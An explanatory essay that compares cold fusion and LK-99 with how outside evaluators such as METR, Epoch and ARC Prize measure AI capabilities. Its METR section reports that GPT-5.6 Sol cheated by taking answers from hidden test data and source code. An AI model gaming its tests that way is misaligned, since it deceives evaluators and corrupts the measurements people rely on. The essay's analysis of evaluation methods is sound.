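# Measured and deployed AI capabilities compared with the unreplicated claims of cold fusion and room-temperature superconductivity

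## What happened with cold fusion and LK-99, and why is AI compared with them?

In March 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, at roughly room temperature in tabletop equipment. Within months, most physicists had stopped taking the claim, known as cold fusion, seriously. In July 2023, a South Korean team presented LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, as the first material to carry electric current without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Other laboratories had largely refuted that claim by mid-August. Both names now stand for sensational scientific claims that come to nothing, and some skeptics compare artificial intelligence (AI) claims to such cases when a company or researcher announces that a model has done something remarkable. A model is a trained AI system, here mostly one that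 produces text, code or actions on a computer.

Some people claim that AI systems can do certain things now, some that the systems will do much more soon, and some that this is dangerous. The cold fusion and LK-99 claims were about what an apparatus or a material was doing at the time, so the comparison, if it works, works mainly against claims about present AI capability. A forecast can fail even if every measurement behind it was sound, and whether a capable system is dangerous is a separate question.

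### The argument and the reply

Written out in steps, the skeptical argument is short:

1. Sensational scientific claims have often collapsed once outsiders examined them, as cold fusion did in 1989 and LK-99 in 2023.
2. Claims about powerful AI are sensational scientific claims.
3. So one should heavily discount claims about powerful AI.

This is reasoning from a reference class, a group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new claim is to be true. The form of reasoning is sound, and someone who knew only that a press conference had announced a world-changing discovery would do well to bet against it. But the first premise includes only failures. The copper-oxide superconductors that Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported in 1986 also caused a sensation, and other laboratories soon reproduced the result. The two won a Nobel Prize in 1987. A reference class also gives only a starting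 estimate, which further evidence can change. For illustration, if one such claim in twenty holds up, the starting odds are 1:19. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise the odds to 100:19, a probability of about 84%.

People who reply to the skeptics usually offer evidence of that sort. They argue that fusion in a jar and superconductivity in LK-99 disappeared when other people tried to reproduce them, whereas AI capabilities hold up when parties other than the developers test the systems and very many people use them. They can accept the first premise in full. The dispute is over whether AI still belongs with the failures once we know more about it than that it is sensational.

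Several writers have made arguments similar to the skeptical one. Romero (2023), in *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz Has Exposed the Trap of the Generative AI*, compared the excitement over LK-99 with the excitement over AI before the LK-99 affair had ended, but treated the superconductor as the potentially greater discovery and AI as overblown by comparison. Levine, in *Cargo Cult AI*, likens the belief that large language models (models trained on large amounts of text) are an early form of general intelligence to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science. Feynman took the name from islanders who were said to have built imitation airstrips in the hope that supply planes would return. Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, groups AI with expert systems, the semantic web, virtual reality and conventional (hot) fusion energy.

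The most substantive complaint came from the science writer John Horgan, who argued in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* that AI research had its own replication crisis. Replication means that people independent of those who first claimed a result obtain it again. In the version that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Horgan cites a review in which only 15% of AI studies had shared their code. If that were still the only evidence on replication, AI claims would share the worst defect of the cold fusion and LK-99 claims, and the reply to the comparison would fail at its first step.

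### Cold fusion in 1989

On 23 March 1989, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton announced at a press conference that they had achieved fusion in a simple electrochemical cell. The *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* carried the news that same day, before any scientific journal had (Goodwin, 1989, *Fusion in a Flask*). The cell was a glass jar of heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. A current ran between a palladium electrode and a surrounding grid of platinum wire. Palladium absorbs large amounts of deuterium, and Pons and Fleischmann hoped that deuterium nuclei packed into the metal would come close enough together to fuse.

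The main evidence was "excess heat": the cell seemed to give off more heat than the electricity going in could explain. Measuring this is harder than it sounds. In an open cell, part of the electrical energy splits the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen gas, which bubble away and take that energy with them. The experimenter has to subtract it. With a current I and a voltage V, the calculation is

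excess power = measured heat − I × (V − 1.527 volts)

where the 1.527 volts stand for the energy that leaves with the gas. The formula assumes that all the gas really does leave. If some of it recombines inside the cell, it gives its energy back as ordinary heat, and the experimenter books that heat as excess. At 5 volts the correction amounts to about 31% of the input power, so there is plenty of room for a mistake.

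The US Department of Energy convened a panel that spent six months investigating the claims and visited several of the laboratories. Its report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), found that most of the claimed excesses were much smaller than this correction. Closed cells recombine the gases and so need no correction, and most experimenters who used them reported no excess.

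Other scientists tried to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement, without proper instructions. According to Goodwin, some worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs of Pons holding it. A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had to guess an ingredient of the solution and at first got it wrong. When the editor of *Nature* asked Pons and Fleischmann for more detail on the paper they had submitted, they said they were too busy and withdrew it.

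Some groups reported confirmations anyway, and some later withdrew them. On 11 April a group at Texas A&M University announced excess energies of 20 to 80%, but it withdrew the result on 19 June, during the panel's visit. The field had an earlier example from the late 1920s, when the German chemists Friedrich Paneth and Kurt Peters reported that palladium turned hydrogen into helium at room temperature, then later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

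By the autumn, the panel could list five groups with published or submitted results showing excess heat and thirteen with results showing none. Its unpublished reports were more evenly divided, with eleven groups seeing heat or bursts of it in some cells and thirteen seeing nothing. These counts are weak evidence, but the panel had better reasons for doubt. When a group that reported heat supplied complete cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually did not confirm the effect. On its visits, the panel never saw a cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

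Nuclear physics also provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's skill at repeating the experiment. Deuterium fusion produces neutrons, tritium (a form of hydrogen heavier than deuterium) and helium in known proportions. One watt of fusion heat implies roughly a trillion of these products every second. Pons and Fleischmann reported a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat figure implied. Energetic neutrons are easier to measure than heat in these experiments, so if the heat had come from any known fusion reaction, researchers should have noticed the neutrons first.

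The panel reached five conclusions in November 1989:

1. The reports of excess heat "do not present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy will result" from the phenomenon.
2. They do not present convincing evidence that the heat, if real, comes from a nuclear process, since no experiment found fusion products to match it.
3. The evidence for a new nuclear process called cold fusion "is not persuasive".
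4. What physicists know about hydrogen in solids gives the idea no support. Deuterium atoms in palladium sit more than twice as far apart as they do in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not fuse.
5. Fusion of this type would contradict what physicists had learned about nuclear reactions over the previous fifty years, and would need "an entirely new nuclear process".

The panel advised against research centers and special funding, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It said that nobody had shown cold fusion to be real, but did not say that anyone had disproved it. These conclusions were milder than the affair's reputation would suggest.

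### The dissent, and the searches since

Some scholars think even this was too hasty. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that the vast majority of the experiments done between March and October 1989 were not replications. They say a real replication needs a complete and reliable protocol and the same materials, methods and measurements, except where the experimenter intends a change. Nobody outside Utah had everything this required. They also cite Peter Hagelstein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who pointed out that Fleischmann and Pons reported heat in 10 to 20% of their palladium electrodes, while MIT's well-known failed attempt tested only one. Drawing on an argument of Price's, they add that wrongly dismissing a possible source of clean energy is a serious mistake.

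Messinger and Metzler are not neutral. They belong to an MIT team in a US government program on the subject, and they call their paper a "partial" history, meaning both incomplete and biased.

The point about replication is a very good one against MIT's experiment, because if each electrode has a 10 to 20% chance of working, a single electrode will show nothing 80 to 90% of the time even when the effect is real. It is weaker against the whole record. Six of the thirteen negative groups in the panel's list gave the number of cells they had run, about fifty in total. At a success rate of 10% per cell, fifty straight failures would happen about once in two hundred tries. That figure is a little unfair to the proponents, because it leaves out the groups that did report heat. But when those groups are included, the successes cluster by laboratory. One group at Texas A&M found heat in three of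 ten cells and a Minnesota group in two of three, while a government laboratory in Idaho found it in none of more than twenty. Either the successful laboratories had a skill they could not pass on, or they had a source of error that the others lacked. Missing instructions would explain why the first possibility stayed open for so long, but they don't show that it was true, and they don't explain the missing neutrons.

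Messinger and colleagues can point to one exact replication. The electrochemist Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, wrote in 2008 that as far as he knew, only a French team under Lonchampt had tried to copy the original apparatus exactly, and that it had succeeded. The team reported excess heat of 0 to 5% below 70 °C, about 10% up to 99 °C, and as much as 150% at boiling. One success by one team, with the striking figure only at boiling, is some evidence, but it is weak support for a claim that would require new physics.

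The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, at the request of researchers in the field, and sent their best evidence to eighteen reviewers. Its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) says that the reviewers split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. Of those who commented on whether nuclear reactions were taking place, two-thirds found the evidence inconclusive, one reviewer found it convincing, and the rest were somewhat convinced. The proponents had proposed helium as a product of the reaction, but they reported it in only five of sixteen heat-producing cells, at levels close to those in background air. Most reviewers, including those who accepted the excess heat, said that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade of work. Hagelstein, who helped write the submission, disputed the tallies, according to Scientific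 American's *Back to Square One*.

Starting in 2015, Google funded about a dozen cold fusion projects with some thirty researchers, kept the program confidential, and let the scientists publish in *Nature* in 2019. According to Messinger and colleagues, the teams found no sign of the effect. The teams also said they had struggled to produce the conditions under which proponents expect it, so dismissing cold fusion in 1989 had perhaps been premature. Messinger and colleagues object that these experiments, too, were approximations rather than replications, because the original protocols are still incomplete.

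Cold fusion research still received public funding. The European Union gave nearly €4 million to one project and €5.7 million to another for 2020 to 2024. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, put about $10 million into eight projects and asked them to prioritize detecting nuclear radiation over measuring heat, a sensible change because the heat measurements had been so unreliable. In 2025 Dubey and colleagues, from the larger European project, reported signs of a new channel for the reaction between deuterium nuclei at very low energies. That would be interesting nuclear physics, but it would not by itself vindicate the 1989 claims of excess heat. Messinger and colleagues interpret early reports from the ARPA-E program as a success, but they are members of that program, which is a reason to wait for independent assessments.

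### LK-99 in 2023

The LK-99 claim was resolved faster and more clearly than cold fusion. A superconductor carries current with zero resistance and expels magnetic fields. Every confirmed one needs extreme cold, extreme pressure or both. On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues posted two preprints, papers not yet peer-reviewed, in which they claimed that LK-99 was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. As evidence, they offered a video of a sample partly hovering over a magnet and measurements showing a sharp fall in resistance as the material cooled.

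This time there was a published recipe that needed only modest equipment, and one group in Prague streamed its attempt live. But *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests* (Harris, 2023) quotes Ross Colman of that group, who complained that the recipe left out the equipment's dimensions, how the temperature should change between stages, and the fact that the material melts at 925 °C. Meanwhile, theorists calculated that a compound with the right formula might have electronic features that sometimes go with superconductivity, which people on social media treated as near confirmation.

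The levitation video was the first evidence for LK-99 to be discredited. A superconductor floats freely over a magnet, and one can spin it or turn it upside down, but the sample in the video kept one edge on the magnet. Derrick VanGennep, a former condensed-matter researcher, glued iron filings to a graphite pellet and filmed it doing much the same thing (Garisto, *Nature*, August 2023). A team at Peking University then found "half-levitation" in its own LK-99 and traced it to ordinary ferromagnetism, the property that makes iron stick to magnets.

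The fall in resistance was harder to explain. The Korean team had reported a tenfold drop, from about 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimeters, at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who works on copper sulfide, recognized that temperature. Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at about that point, and the LK-99 recipe produces a great deal of it. For each part of the intended crystal, the reaction leaves over 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulfur. The Korean team had listed copper sulfide among the impurities in its sample.

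Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, tested the idea at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They first measured pure copper sulfide, whose resistivity fell more than two-thousandfold within about four degrees as it cooled through about 112 °C, without reaching zero. They then made LK-99 samples containing about 5% and about 70% copper sulfide. The resistivity of the 70% sample dropped sharply, much like that of the Korean sample. Garisto reports that the resistivity of the 5% sample rose smoothly as it cooled, but Zhu and colleagues report a jump in that sample too, near 97 °C. The transition also occurred at different temperatures on warming and on cooling, which is typical of a crystal changing its structure but not expected of a material becoming superconducting.

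Two further experiments came close to proving this strong suspicion by removing the copper sulfide. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes washing it out of finished samples, after which the jump near 110 °C was gone. At the University of Houston, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, followed the Korean recipe and reproduced, at least qualitatively, every electrical and magnetic anomaly except the levitation. When they made LK-99 by a route that leaves no copper sulfide, the anomalies disappeared and the material was an extremely good insulator. Pure copper sulfide showed the anomalies by itself. The paper's last author, Paul Chu, had co-chaired a workshop on cold fusion in October 1989, where he and his co-chair said that artifacts and human error could not explain cold fusion's effects.

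Other labs reproduced LK-99's anomalies rather well. The mistake was in interpreting the measurements, and researchers found it by asking what else could produce the same curve. The usual reply to AI skeptics therefore needs some revision. An AI test score could likewise be reproducible but come from something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Independent measurement, meaning a test that someone other than the developer runs and scores, protects against invented or mistaken numbers but does not by itself prevent people from misinterpreting correct ones.

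The case of Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, is different because an investigation for the university concluded in 2024 that he had committed research misconduct, including fabricating data. In 2020 Dias and colleagues had reported superconductivity at 15 °C in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen, under about 2.6 million atmospheres of pressure. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022. In 2023 the group made a similar claim for a lutetium compound at far lower pressure, and *Nature* retracted that paper too. Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University, told Harris that the LK-99 team, by contrast, were "competent scientists who believed they were right" and had been misled by the material. Repeating a measurement and looking for rival explanations will eventually expose an honest error, but outsiders also need the raw data to detect fabrication.

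### When a failure proves nothing

The LK-99 episode lasted about a month. Cold fusion has had two government reviews and a Google-funded search, and a small community still works on it. Part of the difference comes from a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied the early search for gravitational waves, called the experimenters' regress. Scientists could tell whether a detector worked only by seeing whether it picked up the waves, but they needed a working detector to know whether there were waves to pick up. Nobody notices this circularity when scientists already agree on what the right answer looks like, but when they dispute whether the effect exists, each side can judge the apparatus by whether it gives the result that side expects.

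Cold fusion had this problem. Norman Ramsey, co-chairman of the 1989 panel, wrote most of the preamble to its report, which describes the problem in almost the same terms. When a sound experiment finds no fusion, a proponent can dismiss the result by saying that the cell, for some unknown reason, did not work. Ramsey had threatened to resign unless the panel included the preamble.

Proponents offered an explanation for the failed replications. At a conference in December 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat depended on how much deuterium the palladium had absorbed. As the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, whom Messinger and colleagues quote at length, described the claim in 1994, excess heat never appeared below a ratio of 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom and essentially always appeared above it. Few of the early experimenters had reached such a ratio, which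 is difficult to do, so on this view their failures were not evidence against cold fusion.

In principle this was the right kind of proposal, though it can sound like an excuse, because one can measure an electrode's loading without knowing whether the cell has produced any heat. A loading threshold therefore makes the claim testable. If the palladium is loaded past 0.85 and no heat appears, the claim is wrong. The prediction that heat would "essentially always" appear was bold, and later results did not bear it out. In their 2004 submission the proponents spoke of fusion at a ratio of about 0.95, and said that they could reproduce the heat at will under the proper conditions. Most of the reviewers said that the effects were not repeatable. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) reports about eight years of work by a sympathetic team. Excess heat appeared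 in its electrochemical cells less than 6% of the time, and the team never found what triggered it. A believer can always say that some further condition was missing, such as the right grain or surface of the metal, and each time that could be true. But if the heat is the only sign that the conditions were right, the regress returns and no failure can count against the claim.

LK-99 could have gone the same way. Its fans online blamed the failures on badly made samples, and Colman pointed out to Harris that if only a single grain in a batch of several grams were the superconductor, nobody could ever reproduce the result. That is still logically possible, but it stopped mattering once critics could make the famous signal appear with copper sulfide and disappear without it. Cold fusion's critics can point to plausible sources of error, such as recombining gas and drifting calibrations, but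 not to a single cause that they can add to a cell and take out again.

AI testing has a similar regress on a smaller scale. When a model fails at a task, its defenders can say that the tester used the wrong prompt or gave it too little computing time, and sometimes they are right. As with the palladium experiments, the solution is to specify the conditions before the test, without defining them by whether it succeeds.

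### Four things to check

Cold fusion and LK-99 shared several features that people could have noticed before the outcomes were known. Asking whether AI has the same features is a fairer test than judging it by how sensational the claims are.

1. How many people hold the effect? In 1989 a handful of laboratories had cells that they said produced heat, and fifteen years later the whole field numbered perhaps several hundred people worldwide, by the estimate in Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion*. The sample in the LK-99 video belonged to one team, which did not pass it around. Of an AI system one should ask whether strangers can get at it without the developer's help, and whether they see what the developer saw.

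2. Is there a protocol that works in other hands? As late as 2021 ARPA-E, which was then preparing to fund the field, acknowledged that cold fusion still lacked a widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand. LK-99's recipe worked well enough to reproduce the anomalies and never to produce a superconductor. For AI, a protocol means the exact model, the prompts and tools, the scoring rule and the number of attempts.

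3. How far does the effect stand clear of the measurement error? Apart from some unexplained bursts, cold fusion's excess was mostly a matter of a few percent up to about 30% of the input power, in an instrument with known ways of being wrong by that much. LK-99 needs a finer distinction. Its drop in resistance was large and easy to measure, but superconductivity requires zero, and 0.002 ohm-centimeters is about a thousand times the resistivity of ordinary copper wire. An AI score can likewise be far above chance and still far below what the announcement implied.

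4. Does anything run on it? The University of Utah's press release promised that the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology". The university's president then suggested to Congress that it put in $25 million to $40 million toward a $100 million institute. More than thirty-five years on, the Japanese company Clean Planet has industrial partners, plans for a boiler, and a grant of a billion yen from the Tokyo government, but Messinger and colleagues, who admire it, concede that neither it nor anyone else has released a working prototype reactor. No device has ever used LK-99 as a superconductor. A product is weaker evidence than it looks, since people also buy things that do not work. The lack of any product after decades of trying is much harder to explain away.

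## Who outside the developers measures AI systems, and what have they found?

Nonprofits, government institutes and outside companies all test AI models. They can do this more easily than the 1989 panel could test a cold fusion cell, because they can reach most models over the internet.

Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures how well agents handle long technical tasks. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Epoch AI collects statistics on AI and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The ARC Prize foundation maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models and wrote Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR now uses. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the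 Commerce Department. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and concluded that they lagged behind American ones. This finding would be more credible if a group outside the US government also reached it. The company Artificial Analysis scores models for people deciding which one to use.

These testers' results sometimes differ from what developers announce. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), presented Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee of Epoch AI used a different index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and put Astra first, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164 and Sol's 162. The two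 testers rank the models differently, but the scores are close. Neither found that Astra's abilities disappeared when someone other than OpenAI ran the test.

### How a test works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the fullest public description of an outside test. METR first arranges access to the model and connects it to a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results of each step. The staff then try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They run the real test only afterward, on a separate and larger set of tasks, so they cannot adjust the setup to the tasks being scored.

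The model gets six independent attempts at each task, with limits on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It gets several attempts because a model often does different things each time. A model that solves a task half the time will fail a single attempt half the time, but will fail all six only about once in 64. MIT's cold fusion experiment had the same problem as a single attempt because it used only one palladium electrode. Programs score the attempts, then staff check whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

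### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The human time measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks while being timed. They have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as a failure if the person gave up, answered wrongly or took more than eight hours. The length of a task is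 the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are. On the other hand, the experts are new to each project, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

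Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6 (a β of about 0.87). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 at a 50% chance of success and ln 4, or 1.386, at 80%. To raise the chance from 50% to 80%, the task length has to be halved 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 times. The 80% horizon is therefore 4 / 2^2.31, or about 0.81 hours (48 minutes). On the same curve, the model would succeed at about 35% of 8-hour tasks. Someone who hears it called a "four-hour"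 model may be surprised that it fails one in five 48-minute tasks.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates error bars by drawing random samples from its data, first of task families, then of tasks, then of attempts, and recomputing the horizon for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were included, but not for errors in the human completion times.

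### What METR found

With METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026, the group enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These are some of the new estimates:

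| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

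The intervals are wide, but the lowest plausible value for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the highest plausible value for GPT-4. No cold fusion effect ever exceeded its margin of error by so much. Mistakes in the human completion times can't easily explain the difference between the models, because every model is tested on the same tasks with the same human times.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own program to Inspect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. The differences were larger on the old tasks, but all fell within the error bars.

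The speed of the trend depends more on the choice of tasks. METR first reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the revision left that figure unchanged. For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. Since 2024 it was 89 days, or just over four doublings a year. METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave one to four as the likely range. An error in the horizons' length matters less when growth is this fast. If every horizon were ten times too long, a trend with a doubling time of 131 days would reach any given length only about 14 months later.

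A serious weakness is that METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and researchers estimated the rest. In a March 2026 note on the method's assumptions, METR calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks in any noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which probably exaggerates the best models' horizons. METR suggested that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader, by 25 to 40%, though the uncertainty is very large. METR also reported a mistake in its own statistics, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

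### When a test becomes too easy

Once models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more capable. They call this saturation. It also affects METR's horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, because METR can locate that point only if the model fails a good number of long tasks.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that even the enlarged task set was close to this state. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

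Near the limit of what the tasks can measure, small choices in the analysis have large and sometimes strange effects. METR's March note estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Treating the model as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, lowered the estimate to 9 hours. Its few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve took longer to fall to 50%. Without the 34 tasks that METR had made public, the estimate was 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

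*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured Astra's ability to answer at once, without any written reasoning. The researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them. On the short-answer benchmarks, the usual curve gave a time horizon of 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, although Astra itself had not changed. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

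When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol sometimes took answers from hidden test data or source code it had found. Counting those attempts as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR said it did not consider any of these a robust measurement, so quoting one without the others misuses the report.

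In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People's times for the added tasks are again estimates, which is hard to avoid when a task would take weeks, but the measure therefore relies less and less on timing people.

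### FrontierMath and MirrorCode

Mathematical ability is simpler to test, because a program can check the answers without timing anyone. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is research-level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day Astra launched in September 2026, reported that the model scored 97.6% on a revised version, which OpenAI rounded to 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved.

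OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and received most of the problems with their solutions, while Epoch kept some back. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced a record score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. OpenAI agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. This was a bad arrangement for a test whose value depends on nobody having seen the answers, and it gave real reason to doubt middling scores.

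The doubt is smaller at 97.6%. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so the model missed about one and must have solved nearly all of any problems that OpenAI had never received. Astra also got the highest mathematics score Epoch had ever recorded on its index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Epoch has since made a test that avoids the problem of ownership. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No sponsor can receive the solutions in advance, because none existed when Epoch chose the problems.

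MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Epoch and METR built together, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents can complete such tasks when they would take people weeks. An agent can easily compare its copy with the original at every stage to find out how much work remains. Most projects that take people weeks have no finished original to compare with, and METR found agents significantly weaker where the work called for strategic judgment. MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can sustain very long pieces of work when they can check their progress this easily.

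### When outsiders get a lower score

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. These explanations are plausible, but customers who bought o3 because of the 25% score did not get the performance OpenAI had announced.

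A better-documented case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The run with the second harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

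Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, sides with the lower figure, 62.7%. This goes too far, because nothing in ARC Prize's description of the second harness is specific to these games, and a person who had to forget their train of thought after every move would also play worse. But 99.9% is a score for the model together with its memory settings, and a developer who reports it without the 62.7% omits information that a buyer with a different setup needs. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%, again only with the special harness.

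Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools and computing budget that gets the best performance from a model. Developers can always excuse a disappointing result by saying that the tester prompted the model badly. Cold fusion's supporters similarly blamed disappointing results on badly loaded palladium, but this did not win acceptance for their claims, which raises the question of why anyone should accept such an excuse from OpenAI.

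In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning and did not condense long conversations. With settings that kept the reasoning and condensed the conversations, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A developer's report on its own model is weak evidence by itself, but in September an outside organization, ARC Prize, tested Astra with and without these settings. Astra scored higher with them at every effort level ARC Prize compared, including 98.4% against 38.6% at medium effort.

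This resembles the copper sulfide experiments with LK-99 more than it resembles cold fusion. Testers can switch the setting on and off and see the score change accordingly. They can also verify that the setting is on without looking at the score, which lets them escape the experimenters' regress. Cold fusion's loading threshold was measurable too, but reaching it did not reliably produce heat.

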